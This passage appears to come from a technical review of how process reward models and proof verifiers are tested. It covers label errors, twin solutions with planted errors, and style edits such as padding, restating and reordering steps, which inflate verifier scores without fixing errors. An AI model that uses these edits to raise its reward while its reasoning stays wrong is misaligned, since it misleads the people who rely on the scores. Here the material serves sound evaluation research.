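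Stronger models differ widely in strictness. On *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of valid proofs but rejected only 38% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 79% of valid proofs and rejected 73% of invalid ones. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness about things like conventional omissions and notation. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats strictness as something developers can adjust by steering the verifier's internal activations. A developer might therefore raise F1 by making a lenient verifier stricter, without improving its grasp of the mathematics.

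Specialized training can still improve a verifier's verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on expert labels and had it check each proof eight times, accepting the proof only if every check passed. It scored 82.1 on 94 held-out proofs, against 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The score covers only the verdict, not the error's location or the reasons given. Training that rewarded good reasons also gave slightly better verdicts than training that rewarded verdicts alone (69.0 against 66.4, before adding more data and repeated checks). Unlike a standard PRM, this verifier writes out its analysis. The results so far suggest that working through the proof matters more than whether the model is a specialist.

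Best-of-N selection, the usual way to test a PRM, would not reveal any of this. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions per problem and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between success at choosing and *PRMBench* scores. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* chose slightly better than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, despite scoring 47.0 on *PRMBench* to Qwen's 65.5. The seven PRMs chose about equally well, though, so their order may be mostly noise. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* has a cleaner comparison, which shows that a PRM can learn to pick good solutions from final answers alone but needs step labels to find errors well. When its PRM was trained only on whether final answers were right, the best-of-N score fell by 0.2 points and the *ProcessBench* score by 9.6.

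### Errors in the labels

All these scores depend on the labels being correct, and some labels are wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. They credit the figure to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues on training DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model. That paper is not an audit of PRM800K, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate. If it is close to right, it affects more than the PRMs trained on the dataset, because the supposedly sound steps in *PRMBench* also come from PRM800K solutions, although Song and colleagues filtered out those that looked poor.

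Locating the first error is difficult even for experts. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, when physicists and a panel of language models both found an error, they chose the same step 51.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.43.

Annotators' mistakes can also make a good verifier look bad. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that rejects a proof as soon as any one of several checks finds an error. The most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces. They ran it on *IMO-GradingBench*, a set of olympiad-level proofs graded by people, and reviewed by hand some of the cases counted as false alarms, in which a verifier had rejected a proof with full marks.

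| Verifier | False alarms reviewed | Critical error that graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Nearly all of the weak model's apparent false alarms were indeed false, but about half or more of the strong models' were critical errors that the graders had missed. Such misses can lower a model's score considerably. GPT-5-mini accepted 85% of the proofs with full marks, but if half of its rejections were justified, as in the sample, it accepted about 92% of the valid proofs. The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues, who had an interest in their method doing well, did the review themselves. But they cite specific errors in particular proofs, which other mathematicians can check.

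They conclude that such benchmarks, including *Hard2Verify*, are no longer reliable for the strongest models. Consistent with this, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) repeated the *Hard2Verify* step test with GPT-5.4 in August 2026 and got 85.3, practically the same as the 85.8 GPT-5 scored the year before. GPT-5.4 may be no better at this task, or both models may be close to the highest score the labels allow. In that case, a better verifier would gain nothing, or even lose points for finding errors the annotators missed.

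### What a high score is evidence for

A high first-error score is good evidence that a verifier can locate errors of the kind in that benchmark. Neither guessing positions nor knowing that the final answer is wrong gets a verifier anywhere near 78 on *ProcessBench*. The evidence doesn't carry over well to other kinds of solution, as the fall to 37.3 shows. Even within *Hard2Verify*, results depend on which model made the mistakes. All three frontier models that Pandit and colleagues tested as verifiers caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, more easily than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

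It is harder to tell how the verifier locates the errors. Natural errors may come with signs in the writing. In the MATH portion of *ProcessBench*, 17.8% of the faulty solutions have ten or more steps, compared with 8.9% of the sound ones, so length is some evidence that a solution is faulty, though not of which step is wrong. But a faulty step may also be vaguer than usual, or skip a calculation the model would normally show, and a PRM could learn to mark down steps like that. Zheng and colleagues removed one possible sign by having a model divide all the solutions into steps of a similar kind, but they didn't change the wording. In *PRMBench*, GPT-4o planted the errors in solutions written by another model, so its wording might give them away.

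*AdvancedMathBench* offers somewhat better evidence against a shortcut, because it grades explanations. A model that only detected something odd about step 9 of the proof about circles would have trouble explaining that the proof hadn't shown that a minimum exists. Kong and colleagues also found that, across eleven models, those better at writing proofs were better at rejecting bad ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), as one would expect if finding errors takes mathematical skill. But the better provers also tended to reject more of the valid proofs, so strictness may explain part of the correlation.

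A test like this can't be run on process reward models (PRMs). Even a perfect score on natural errors would not show whether a PRM responded to the mathematics or to the way models write when they make mistakes.

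## How paired solutions separate an error from its style

To separate an error from the writing around it, researchers usually make counterfactual twins, two versions of a solution that differ in one controlled respect. If a PRM's score falls when 28 becomes 24 and every other word stays the same, the writing can't explain the fall.

### Four versions of one solution

One pair of twins can test the effect of either an error or style. Making each change alone and then both together gives four versions, including the original. Comparing them also shows whether good style hides an error. Here are the four versions of step 2 of the pen problem.

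| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 36 − 8 = 28 unbroken pens | Next, we carefully take away the 8 broken pens, which clearly leaves 36 − 8 = 28 unbroken pens |
| Faulty | 36 − 8 = 24 unbroken pens | Next, we carefully take away the 8 broken pens, which clearly leaves 36 − 8 = 24 unbroken pens |

Step 1 is the same in all four versions. Step 3 divides 28 by 4 in the sound ones and 24 by 4 in the faulty ones. Suppose a PRM gives the following scores, which are invented.

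| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sound, polished | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Faulty, plain | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Faulty, polished | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The error effect $E$ is how far the error lowers the score of the edited step, averaged over the two styles. The style effect $S$ is how far polish raises that score, averaged over the sound and faulty versions. The interaction $I$ is how much smaller the drop becomes when the step is polished. If $r$ is the score of step 2, then

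$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_{\text{sound, plain}} - r_{\text{faulty, plain}}) + (r_{\text{sound, polished}} - r_{\text{faulty, polished}})\right]$$

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_{\text{sound, polished}} - r_{\text{sound, plain}}) + (r_{\text{faulty, polished}} - r_{\text{faulty, plain}})\right]$$

$$I = (r_{\text{sound, plain}} - r_{\text{faulty, plain}}) - (r_{\text{sound, polished}} - r_{\text{faulty, polished}})$$

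The error lowers the score by 0.60 in plain style and 0.36 in polished style, so $E$ is 0.48 and $I$ is 0.24. Polish raises the score of the sound step by 0.04 and that of the faulty step by 0.28, so $S$ is 0.16. On average, the error affects the score three times as much as the polish does. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the PRM rejects the false subtraction in plain style but accepts it in polished style, which the average effects alone would not show.

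Part of an interaction can come from the scale of the scores, because a sound step that already scores 0.90 has little room to rise. Converting the scores back to differences between logits removes that ceiling. On that scale, polish adds about 0.55 to the sound step and 1.17 to the faulty one, so the faulty step still gains more, but about twice as much instead of seven times as much.

To measure localization, compare the drop at the edited step with the changes at the other steps. If $d_j$ is the difference between the scores of step $j$ in the sound and faulty twins, both in the same style, and the error is at step $k$, then

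$$L = d_k - \max_{j \neq k} |d_j|.$$

A positive $L$ means the score changed most where the error is. In plain style, the drops at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.60 and 0.52, and $L$ is 0.08. In polished style, they are 0, 0.36 and 0.45, and $L$ is −0.09. The score still drops at the polished error, but it drops more at step 3. Step 3 is also the first step to score below 0.5, so the PRM would place the error there.

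When interpreting $L$ for a PRM, only the steps after step 1 provide a real comparison, because the twins are identical through step 1 and the drop there must be zero. If the training labels counted every step after an error as wrong, a good PRM should also score step 3 lower, which pushes $L$ towards zero. The first score below the cutoff is a fairer measure for such a PRM. Critique models don't output step scores, but a researcher can run the critique many times and use the share of runs that accept each step as its score.

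*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used the four-version design on whole responses to test whether a reward tracked correctness or style. A small model earned the reward when a stronger model mistook its responses for the stronger model's own. For 100 correct responses in each of four subjects, a fixed rule made the answer wrong, a fixed opening line changed the style, and a third version had both edits. On grade-school mathematics, the wrong answer lowered the log of the reward probability by 2.51 on average, while the opening line changed it by 0.78. The style figure averages absolute changes, so rises and falls can't cancel, which makes the comparison somewhat conservative. But the rule changed only the last number in the mathematics responses, and the paper acknowledges that the stronger model may have reacted to the contradiction between the working and the answer. The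 experiment also tested only one change of style.

### Building the twins

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) sets rules for constructing the faulty solution in each pair. Both solutions must have identical steps before the error. The edited step must not follow from those steps, and everything after it must follow from the corrupted result. The solutions are chains of symbolic logic, where a program called a prover can check whether one statement follows from others.

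Building a pair starts with a verified solution. Chi and Wang build theirs backwards from a target conclusion and have the prover check each step. Most mathematics problems don't come with a prover, so *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) starts from model-written solutions whose final answers are correct. That is a weaker guarantee, because a solution can reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. About 31% of the correct-answer solutions in *ProcessBench* do, though older and weaker models wrote them. If the "sound" twin contains an error, a verifier that correctly flags it is marked wrong.

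The error should go in a step that later steps use, or it will have no consequences. Step 2 of the pen problem qualifies because the division uses its result.

The planted error should suit the step. Chi and Wang choose from mistakes that are easy to make with the step's rule. If the rule is that exactly one of two statements is true, the error might be to treat both as true or both as false. Taşaltı and colleagues apply fixed text edits to numbers, without a language model. They shift a number by one or two, swap two digits or change one digit, so the wrong value is a near miss.

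The new claim then needs checking against the prefix, because a changed claim can still be true. If someone replaced "28 unbroken pens" with "at least 24 unbroken pens", the step would be less useful but not false. Chi and Wang ask the prover whether the new conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and they discard the example if it does. This check doesn't suit structural errors, such as a circular argument or a missing intermediate step, because the conclusion may be true even though the reasoning is faulty. Structural errors make up about a fifth of their training examples, and for these they check the direction of the rule and the order of the steps instead.

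Chi and Wang then translate both chains into English, using the same background story and the same wording for each fact. They also ban words like "mistake" and "unsupported" from the faulty steps, because such words would reveal the label. Their description suggests that only the faulty steps got this extra rewording, which could give verifiers that read the English text another clue to the label.

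Finally, someone has to validate both twins. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) report such checks for a study in which 800 people read AI explanations of moral judgments. They planted omissions, contradictions and invented details, and independently varied whether the wording was hedged, neutral or confident. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of the edited explanations, found an unintended one in 3.3%, and judged 97.5% still coherent. A model and two annotators had already screened the sound versions. The set of twins is incomplete because each scenario got only one kind of error, so comparing kinds of error also means comparing different scenarios.

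Leaving out the sound twins is a more serious flaw. The error-finding task in *PRISM-Bench* (2025), which uses visual puzzles, has no error-free solutions, so it does not penalize a verifier that flags everything. Even with sound twins, a correct flag can come from vague suspicion. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asked people to locate a planted error and then name its type, partly to distinguish locating the error from general distrust. Researchers could ask a critique model to do the same.

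### What to do with the later steps

After planting an error such as "36 − 8 = 24", the researcher can leave the later steps unchanged, carry the error through them, or cut the solution off. Each choice gives the verifier a different clue.

| Later steps | What follows "36 − 8 = 24" | Clue it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | The 24 clashes with the 28 |
| Error carried through | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 | The final answer is usually wrong |
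| Cut off | Nothing | The error is always in the last step |

The choice can't affect a PRM's score for step 2, but it matters for later scores, any aggregation of them, and critique models.

The easiest option is to leave the later steps unchanged, as Taşaltı and colleagues do in one of their tests. This keeps the final answer correct. A critique model that detects the clash may mark step 3 as the error, because the clash first becomes visible there. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes more generally between the step that causes a reasoning failure and the step where it first shows, which may come later.

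A propagated error, whose consequences carry through every later step, removes the clash. Chi and Wang make one by having the prover recompute the later steps. Taşaltı and colleagues replace every occurrence of the correct final value with the same wrong number. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) changes a number or an operator at one step and then has a model continue from there. A model's continuation reads naturally, but the model may correct the mistake and return to 28, so the researcher has to check that the error remains in the later steps.

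A propagated error also raises the question of how to label step 3 again. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a valid step as one that follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. By this definition, "24 ÷ 4 = 6" is valid. Chi and Wang label it invalid in their training data because the steps before it already contain an error. A PRM trained under one rule will score poorly on a test that uses the other, even if it flags the false subtraction every time.

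*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping only the steps up to and including the first error. But if every faulty solution stops at its error, a verifier can locate every error by naming the last step. Cutting the sound solution in each pair at the same place removes this shortcut. The test then measures whether a verifier can judge one step after a sound prefix. This is a fair test of a PRM, but it no longer tests whether a verifier can find the error in a whole solution.

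Carrying the error through the later steps seems best for most purposes, because the error is then hardest to detect by comparing adjacent steps. However, this also makes the final answer wrong, and separating the two requires further edits that break the reasoning but keep the answer right.

### Differences that slip in with the edit

A language model asked to change one thing in a text often changes others, which can make comparisons between the two versions misleading. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with reward models that score whole texts. The study tested whether the scores depended on an irrelevant feature, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores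 directly would attribute the whole two-point increase to the change of first letter.

Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. The model changes the rewritten review back so that it begins with a vowel again, and they compare the two rewrites. Both lack typos and score −5.6, so the spurious effect disappears. The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the feature under study. This is often plausible for style edits but less so for planted errors, because a model asked to write a convincing mistake may choose its words differently from one asked to repair it.

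A simpler control is to give the correct version a harmless edit of the same kind. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) does this with records of what AI agents did. One faulty version ends with an added claim about an action the agent never took, and its control ends with an added claim that the record supports. Both versions have an extra sentence, so a verifier can't identify the faulty one just by noticing the addition.

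Length is harder to hold fixed. The polished step 2 above is much longer than the plain one, so comparing them would mix the effect of length with the effect of confidence. Park and colleagues isolated confidence by swapping words such as "might" and "clearly", and they checked that the swaps didn't change the length. A study of length would add neutral words and keep the level of confidence the same.

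Planting an error usually changes the final answer too. When Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 of their corrupted solutions by hand, 98% kept the original tone and formatting, which is good evidence against an obvious stylistic clue. But every validated corrupted solution also ended in a wrong answer, so a verifier could have relied on the answer instead of the steps.

An error's position can also mislead. Taşaltı and colleagues plant their number errors between 40% and 70% of the way through a solution, so that a judge can't succeed by checking only the beginning or the end. But if every error is near the middle, flagging the middle becomes a good guess. Errors there may also be unusually easy to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system that diagnoses failed runs of coding agents, located 54% to 57% of the errors in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. After an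 early error, the rest of the run builds on it, so there is no visible turn from right to wrong. Coding runs are much longer than most mathematics solutions, but the result is still a reason to vary where errors are planted.

The scoring should also allow for uncertainty about where the error is. Yeadon and colleagues found that either of two neighbouring steps could often be defended as the first error, so they repeated their analysis with credit for flags one step away. This makes chance matches more likely, so they compared each result with a random choice of steps in the same flagged solutions.

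Some planted errors look like typing slips. If "36 − 8 = 24" is followed by "28 ÷ 4 = 7", a reader could reasonably assume the writer meant 28 and forgive it. Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected the steps after it. When the later steps use the wrong number, the error can't be excused as a typing slip.

False equations are also a poor sample of the mistakes models make. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed solutions to word problems and found a false equation in only 32.9% of them. One of the others multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, and calculated correctly from there. A similar mistake in the pen problem would be to assume 8 broken pens in each box and write "36 − 24 = 12". A verifier that only checked arithmetic would pass this, so a good set of twins needs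 misread questions and wrong plans as well as bad arithmetic.

Researchers can check how closely planted errors match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 solutions in which a model had made a mistake in long multiplication and cut each one off just before the mistake. A program then generated 10,000 artificial errors at each cutoff, and these included nearly all the model's own mistakes. This result is reassuring for multiplication, but a similar match would be much harder to show for proofs, where the range of possible mistakes is far wider.

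### What Chi and Wang found

Chi and Wang tested five general models on 100 of their chains, each seven to ten steps long. They measured how often a model judged a step correctly and how often it found the first error.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
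| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

They conclude that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. To find an error at step 4, a model has to judge four steps in a row correctly. If GPT-5 gets each step right 86.6% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will do this in 0.866⁴, or about 56%, of chains, close to the 57.5% it scored. Gemini's 94.1% gives 83% for an error at step 3 and 78% at step 4, also close to its result. So the two best models score roughly what repeated step classification would produce. The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is more interesting because they judge steps about equally well but differ threefold at finding the first error.

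The sample is also small. Neither 82.5% nor 57.5% of 100 chains is a whole number, so the first-error scores may be based on only some of the chains or averaged over several runs.

Two of their published examples show that even carefully paired solutions can contain clues to which one is faulty. In one, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the error is a missing prerequisite. The faulty chain skips the step establishing that he makes animal-shaped pastries and goes straight to a conclusion that depends on it. It is one step shorter than the correct chain but reaches the same final conclusion. Every claim in it is true, and a verifier that filled in the missing step would accept it. In the other example, the error is in the last step, where the conclusion contradicts the stated goal. The prompt for Chi and Wang's own PRM includes that goal, so the PRM could reject the step by comparing the two.

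Chi and Wang also used their chains as training data. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems, and its average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591. But training on cleanly paired solutions in symbolic logic apparently teaches a model little about where mathematical solutions go wrong. The model's F1 on *ProcessBench* was 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000, while Qwen's PRM of about the same size, trained on mathematics, scored 73.5. A model that scores 4.1 is hardly doing the task, so some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of verdict to give.

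### Repairing the suspected step

The opposite test starts from a failed solution, repairs the suspected step and checks whether the result improves. It has the advantage of using natural errors, and at first it seems to show directly which step caused the failure.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests individual steps in failed runs by AI agents that solve mathematics problems, write code and search the web. For each step, a language model proposes three replacements, and the later steps are run again from each one. A step counts as causally responsible for the failure if at least one replacement leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. The repair rate was highest on grade-school mathematics (52.4%) and lowest on hard search questions (21.9%).

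A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced step was wrong. In the pen problem, someone could leave the false subtraction in place and replace step 3 with "only 8 pens were broken, so 28 remain, and 28 ÷ 4 = 7". The final answer would then be right, and the test would identify step 3 as the error, although its original division was correct. Repeated attempts make a chance success more likely. If each new continuation had a 20% chance of succeeding whatever the replacement said, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 49% of the time.

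A repair may also succeed because the model writing it has seen the correct answer. Bonagiri and colleagues gave the model the answer for reference but told it not to use it directly. Removing the answer made little difference on grade-school mathematics and slightly helped on code, but it cut the repair rate on the hard search questions from 21.9% to about 1%. Most of those search repairs seem to have depended on the answer, whatever was wrong with the original step.

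In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a control to test how much the choice of step contributes when training a language model to grade exam answers. After each step of a wrong grading attempt, they measured which final mark the model was most likely to give. They looked for steps that moved it away from the correct mark, and prioritised those that also drew little on the student's answer, the marking rules and the earlier reasoning. They then rewrote the selected step and sampled four continuations. For the control, they did the same with random steps from similar positions.

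| Step repaired | Biology: correct mark reached | History: correct mark reached |
|---|---|---|
| Selected step | 33.5% | 22.0% |
| Random step, similar position | 30.0% | 16.6% |

Rewriting a random step worked about 90% as often as rewriting the selected one in biology, and 75% as often in history, so most of the successes are weak evidence of which step was responsible. The rewriting model had seen the correct mark and a checklist of what the student's answer covered, so it could correct the grading from almost any step. Wu and colleagues forbade it to state the mark, but a rewritten step can still contain helpful information.

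The comparison may understate how well they chose the steps. The biology attempts were only four or five steps long, so a random draw would sometimes hit the selected step. Several steps in one attempt may also have been wrong. But they don't report the uncertainty of these differences, and they didn't test what happens when the model tries again from the same point without a repair. The method also produced no successful repair for 62.8% of the wrong biology attempts and 76.4% of the wrong history attempts.

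The difference between the two rows, 3.5 percentage points in biology and 5.4 in history, is the best estimate of what the selection itself contributed. A verifier's flags should be compared with a baseline in the same way. Rescuing 40% of failed solutions by repairing the flagged steps would be impressive only if repairing other steps at similar positions rescued far fewer.

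## Whether scores change when only the style changes

A style edit doesn't change whether the reasoning is valid, so it shouldn't change the scores of a verifier that responds to errors. In some experiments on PRMs, lengthening, adding or reordering steps raised scores, but in another, rewording barely changed them. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers combined step scores into a score for the whole solution.

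### Longer steps

*CoLD* (Zheng and colleagues) lengthens the steps of existing solutions in two ways and compares the scores that the same PRM gives the original and longer versions. The first method repeats the text of each step. For example, in a problem asking for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), the duplicated solution works out the radius twice in step 1 and the angle twice in step 2. The second method has DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, rewrite each step in more words, with instructions to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes uncorrected. A hand check of 300 rewritten sentences found that 95.3% kept their meaning. The PRM consistently gave the longer steps higher scores.

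The number of steps didn't change, so the effect must lie in the step scores. This is direct evidence for the second path in the paper's causal graph, which runs from a step through its length to its score. But the paper only plots scores against lengths, without giving the average increase or separating true steps from false ones. That separation matters because a PRM that accepts false steps once they are padded would fail at finding errors, while one that scores padded true steps a little higher is only a nuisance.

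To correct the scores, they would ideally subtract the score of a step that has the same length but no meaning. No such step exists, so they train a small second model, the bias estimator, to stand in for it. They add random noise to the estimator's input, which makes the step hard to understand but leaves its length visible. Training pushes the estimator's output to correlate with length and the PRM's score not to. With the terms of their formula regrouped, the corrected score is

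$$r^* = b\,(r - c) - \alpha\,\ell$$

Here $r$ is the PRM's score, $b$ is the estimator's output on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the step, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The values $c$ = 1.1 and $\alpha$ = 0.0001 worked best on solutions by Llama-3-70B. With $c$ = 1.1, a larger $b$ lowers the result because $r$ is always below 1.1.

In an invented example, a correct step has 20 tokens, a score of 0.90 and a $b$ of 0.50, while its padded version has 60 tokens, a score of 0.94 and a $b$ of 0.60. After correction, both score −0.102. A false step with 20 tokens, a score of 0.30 and a $b$ of 0.50 has a corrected score of −0.402. The correction therefore removes the benefit of padding here, while the false step still scores clearly lower than the correct one.

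The correction doesn't always work as intended. On solutions by MetaMath-Mistral, a smaller mathematics model, $c$ = 0.7 gave the best accuracy. At that setting, $r - c$ is positive for every step that scores above 0.7, so a larger $b$ raises the score of those steps, which is the opposite of the correction's purpose. If very short steps are wrong more often, as Zheng and colleagues believe, even an accurate PRM's scores would correlate somewhat with length, so the right correlation may not be zero.

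They tested the correction with best-of-16 selection on two sets of mathematics problems, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. On Llama-3-70B's solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the mean length of the chosen solution fell from 440 to 258 tokens. Subtracting a simple length penalty, without an estimator, raised accuracy to only 58.2% and reduced mean length to only 398 tokens. On solutions by two smaller models, the full correction raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

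Much of the fall in length comes from the design of the test. Each set of 16 candidates consisted of eight solutions and a longer copy of each. A PRM with no length bias would not favor an original over its copy, so the corrected PRM could cut the mean length just by avoiding copies. The gain in accuracy is more informative, because choosing between an original and a faithful copy can't change whether the answer is right. Length must sometimes have led the PRM to choose a wrong solution over a right one. Part of the gain may come from retraining the PRM alongside the estimator, but correcting the scores of an unchanged PRM still gave 60.1% accuracy.

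The correction may also help PRMs locate errors. The corrected PRM scored 60.9 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 56.5 for a PRM that Qwen's developers trained on the same human labels. Different teams trained the two models, so the difference may have other causes. A later Qwen PRM of the same size scored 73.5 without a length correction, so length bias is probably not the main reason PRMs miss errors.

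### Extra steps

Padding can also add whole steps. Shihab and colleagues inserted restatements, such as "To summarise the progress so far" followed by a paraphrase of the earlier work, into solutions written by Llama-3-70B. The model wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and in half of them it planted an error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong answer. After removing unusable cases, the team scored 4,687 solutions with five PRMs and, for comparison, a critic, which is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that outputs 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

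The inflation rate is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% after an edit. The correlation loss is how much an edit lowers the correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answers. A negative loss means the correlation rose.

| Model | Correlation before editing | Loss: restating | Loss: reordering | Loss: confident words | Inflation: restating | Inflation: reordering | Inflation: confident words |
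|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | – | – | – |

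The 47.6% for Qwen's PRM is the most striking figure, but the solution score for every PRM in the table is the mean of its step scores. Padding can raise that mean even if the PRM scores the original steps as before. By the formula given earlier, adding $m$ steps to a solution of $k$ steps changes the mean by $m/(k+m)$ times the difference between the average scores of the new and old steps.

The mean therefore rises whenever the restatements score higher than the average original step, which can easily happen in a faulty solution. For example, if five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, with the error in step 3, their mean is 0.70. Adding five restatements that each score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.825, and even two would raise it past the 10% threshold for inflation. The PRM still gives the false step 0.2, so the minimum doesn't change. With five restatements, the product of the scores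 falls from 0.091 to 0.070.

No step can score above 1, so a solution whose mean score is already above about 0.91 can't gain 10% from inserted steps. This suggests that the inflated solutions were mostly ones that the PRM already doubted. About half of the solutions were faulty, so an inflation rate of 47.6% is roughly what would result if restating steps inflated the scores of nearly all the faulty solutions and none of the sound ones. Shihab and colleagues don't report separate rates for faulty and sound solutions.

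The critic's results also suggest that the aggregation is the cause. The critic gives one verdict on the whole solution, so there are no scores to average, and restating lowered its correlation by only 0.010. But it is also a different kind of model, so it may be less sensitive to repetition.

Averaging alone doesn't fully explain the drop in correlation. If every solution had the same number of original and inserted steps, and all the restatements got the same score, the means would move closer together but their correlation with correctness would stay the same. The correlation falls only if the edit affects some solutions more than others. Differences in length can cause this, because five restatements make up a larger share of a short solution, and Shihab and colleagues found larger effects on grade-school problems, where solutions are shorter. But the PRM may also score later steps differently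 once a restatement comes before them. In a control test on the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, random neutral filler lowered the correlation by only 0.012, compared with 0.128 for restatements. This suggests that the content of the insertion matters, unless the filler went inside existing steps without adding new ones. Comparing the scores of the original steps before and after the insertion would show whether the PRM scores them differently, but the published results cover only whole solutions.

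The weakness matters wherever developers use the mean step score. Skywork, an AI team at the Chinese company Kunlun, ranks solutions this way when it tests its own PRMs. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, instead matches the result of each step, in order, to a step in a reference solution and gives redundant steps no credit. Extra steps then can't raise the score, but the method needs a reference solution for every problem.

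### Reordered steps

Some steps in a solution don't depend on each other, so reordering them doesn't affect the argument. In an example from Shihab and colleagues, step 1 works out $a$ = 2 × 3 = 6, step 2 works out $b$ = 5 − 1 = 4, and step 3 adds them to get 10, so steps 1 and 2 can be swapped. The team reordered such steps by reversing them or by moving the step with the highest score to the front or the back. This inflated the scores from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM in 32.8% of solutions. Shihab and colleagues infer that some PRMs base a step's score partly on its position.

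Reordering adds no steps, so the formula for insertions doesn't apply, but it can still change the mean score even when the PRM works as intended. Suppose a solution wrongly gives $b$ as 3, and the PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. It might score the steps 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, because the chance drops at the error and stays low. If the false step comes first, the scores become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.3, while the minimum and the last score stay at 0.3. Moving an error later raises the mean, because more steps are scored before the drop.

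This probably accounts for part of the result. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM was trained on continuation labels, so its scores estimate the chance of success, and Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's PRMs as working the same way. Reordering affected these two models most. For the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, Shihab and colleagues also found that the scores of faulty solutions rose while those of sound solutions barely changed. This is also consistent with the explanation, since a sound solution has no drop in score to move.

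Some of the reorderings also made the solution worse. In a hand check of 500 edited solutions, annotators rejected 11.3% of the reorderings, compared with 3.6% of the restatements and 1.1% of the confidence edits. If that rate held for all 5,000 original solutions, about 565 reorderings would be invalid. The team removed only 313 solutions for any reason, so a few hundred bad reorderings may remain in the results, and a change in a PRM's score on those may be justified.

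### Labels and models in the experiment

Shihab and colleagues labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one. Their experiment therefore tests whether solution scores track right answers, not whether a PRM finds the false step. A PRM whose correlation falls after restating may still give the false step the lowest score in the solution, as in the example with the 0.2. A PRM would even do worse on this test for flagging the bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

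Some of the model names in the experiment don't match public releases. It lists a Skywork PRM with 8 billion parameters, but Skywork's release has PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion, and its 8-billion model is a chat model. It also lists a DeepSeekMath PRM, but that family has only a base model, an instruction-tuned model and one trained by reinforcement learning. The PRM it lists from RLHFlow, an open-source project on training models from feedback, is in RLHFlow's public list, but the reference given is for a different PRM, which RLHFlow trained on its DeepSeek dataset.

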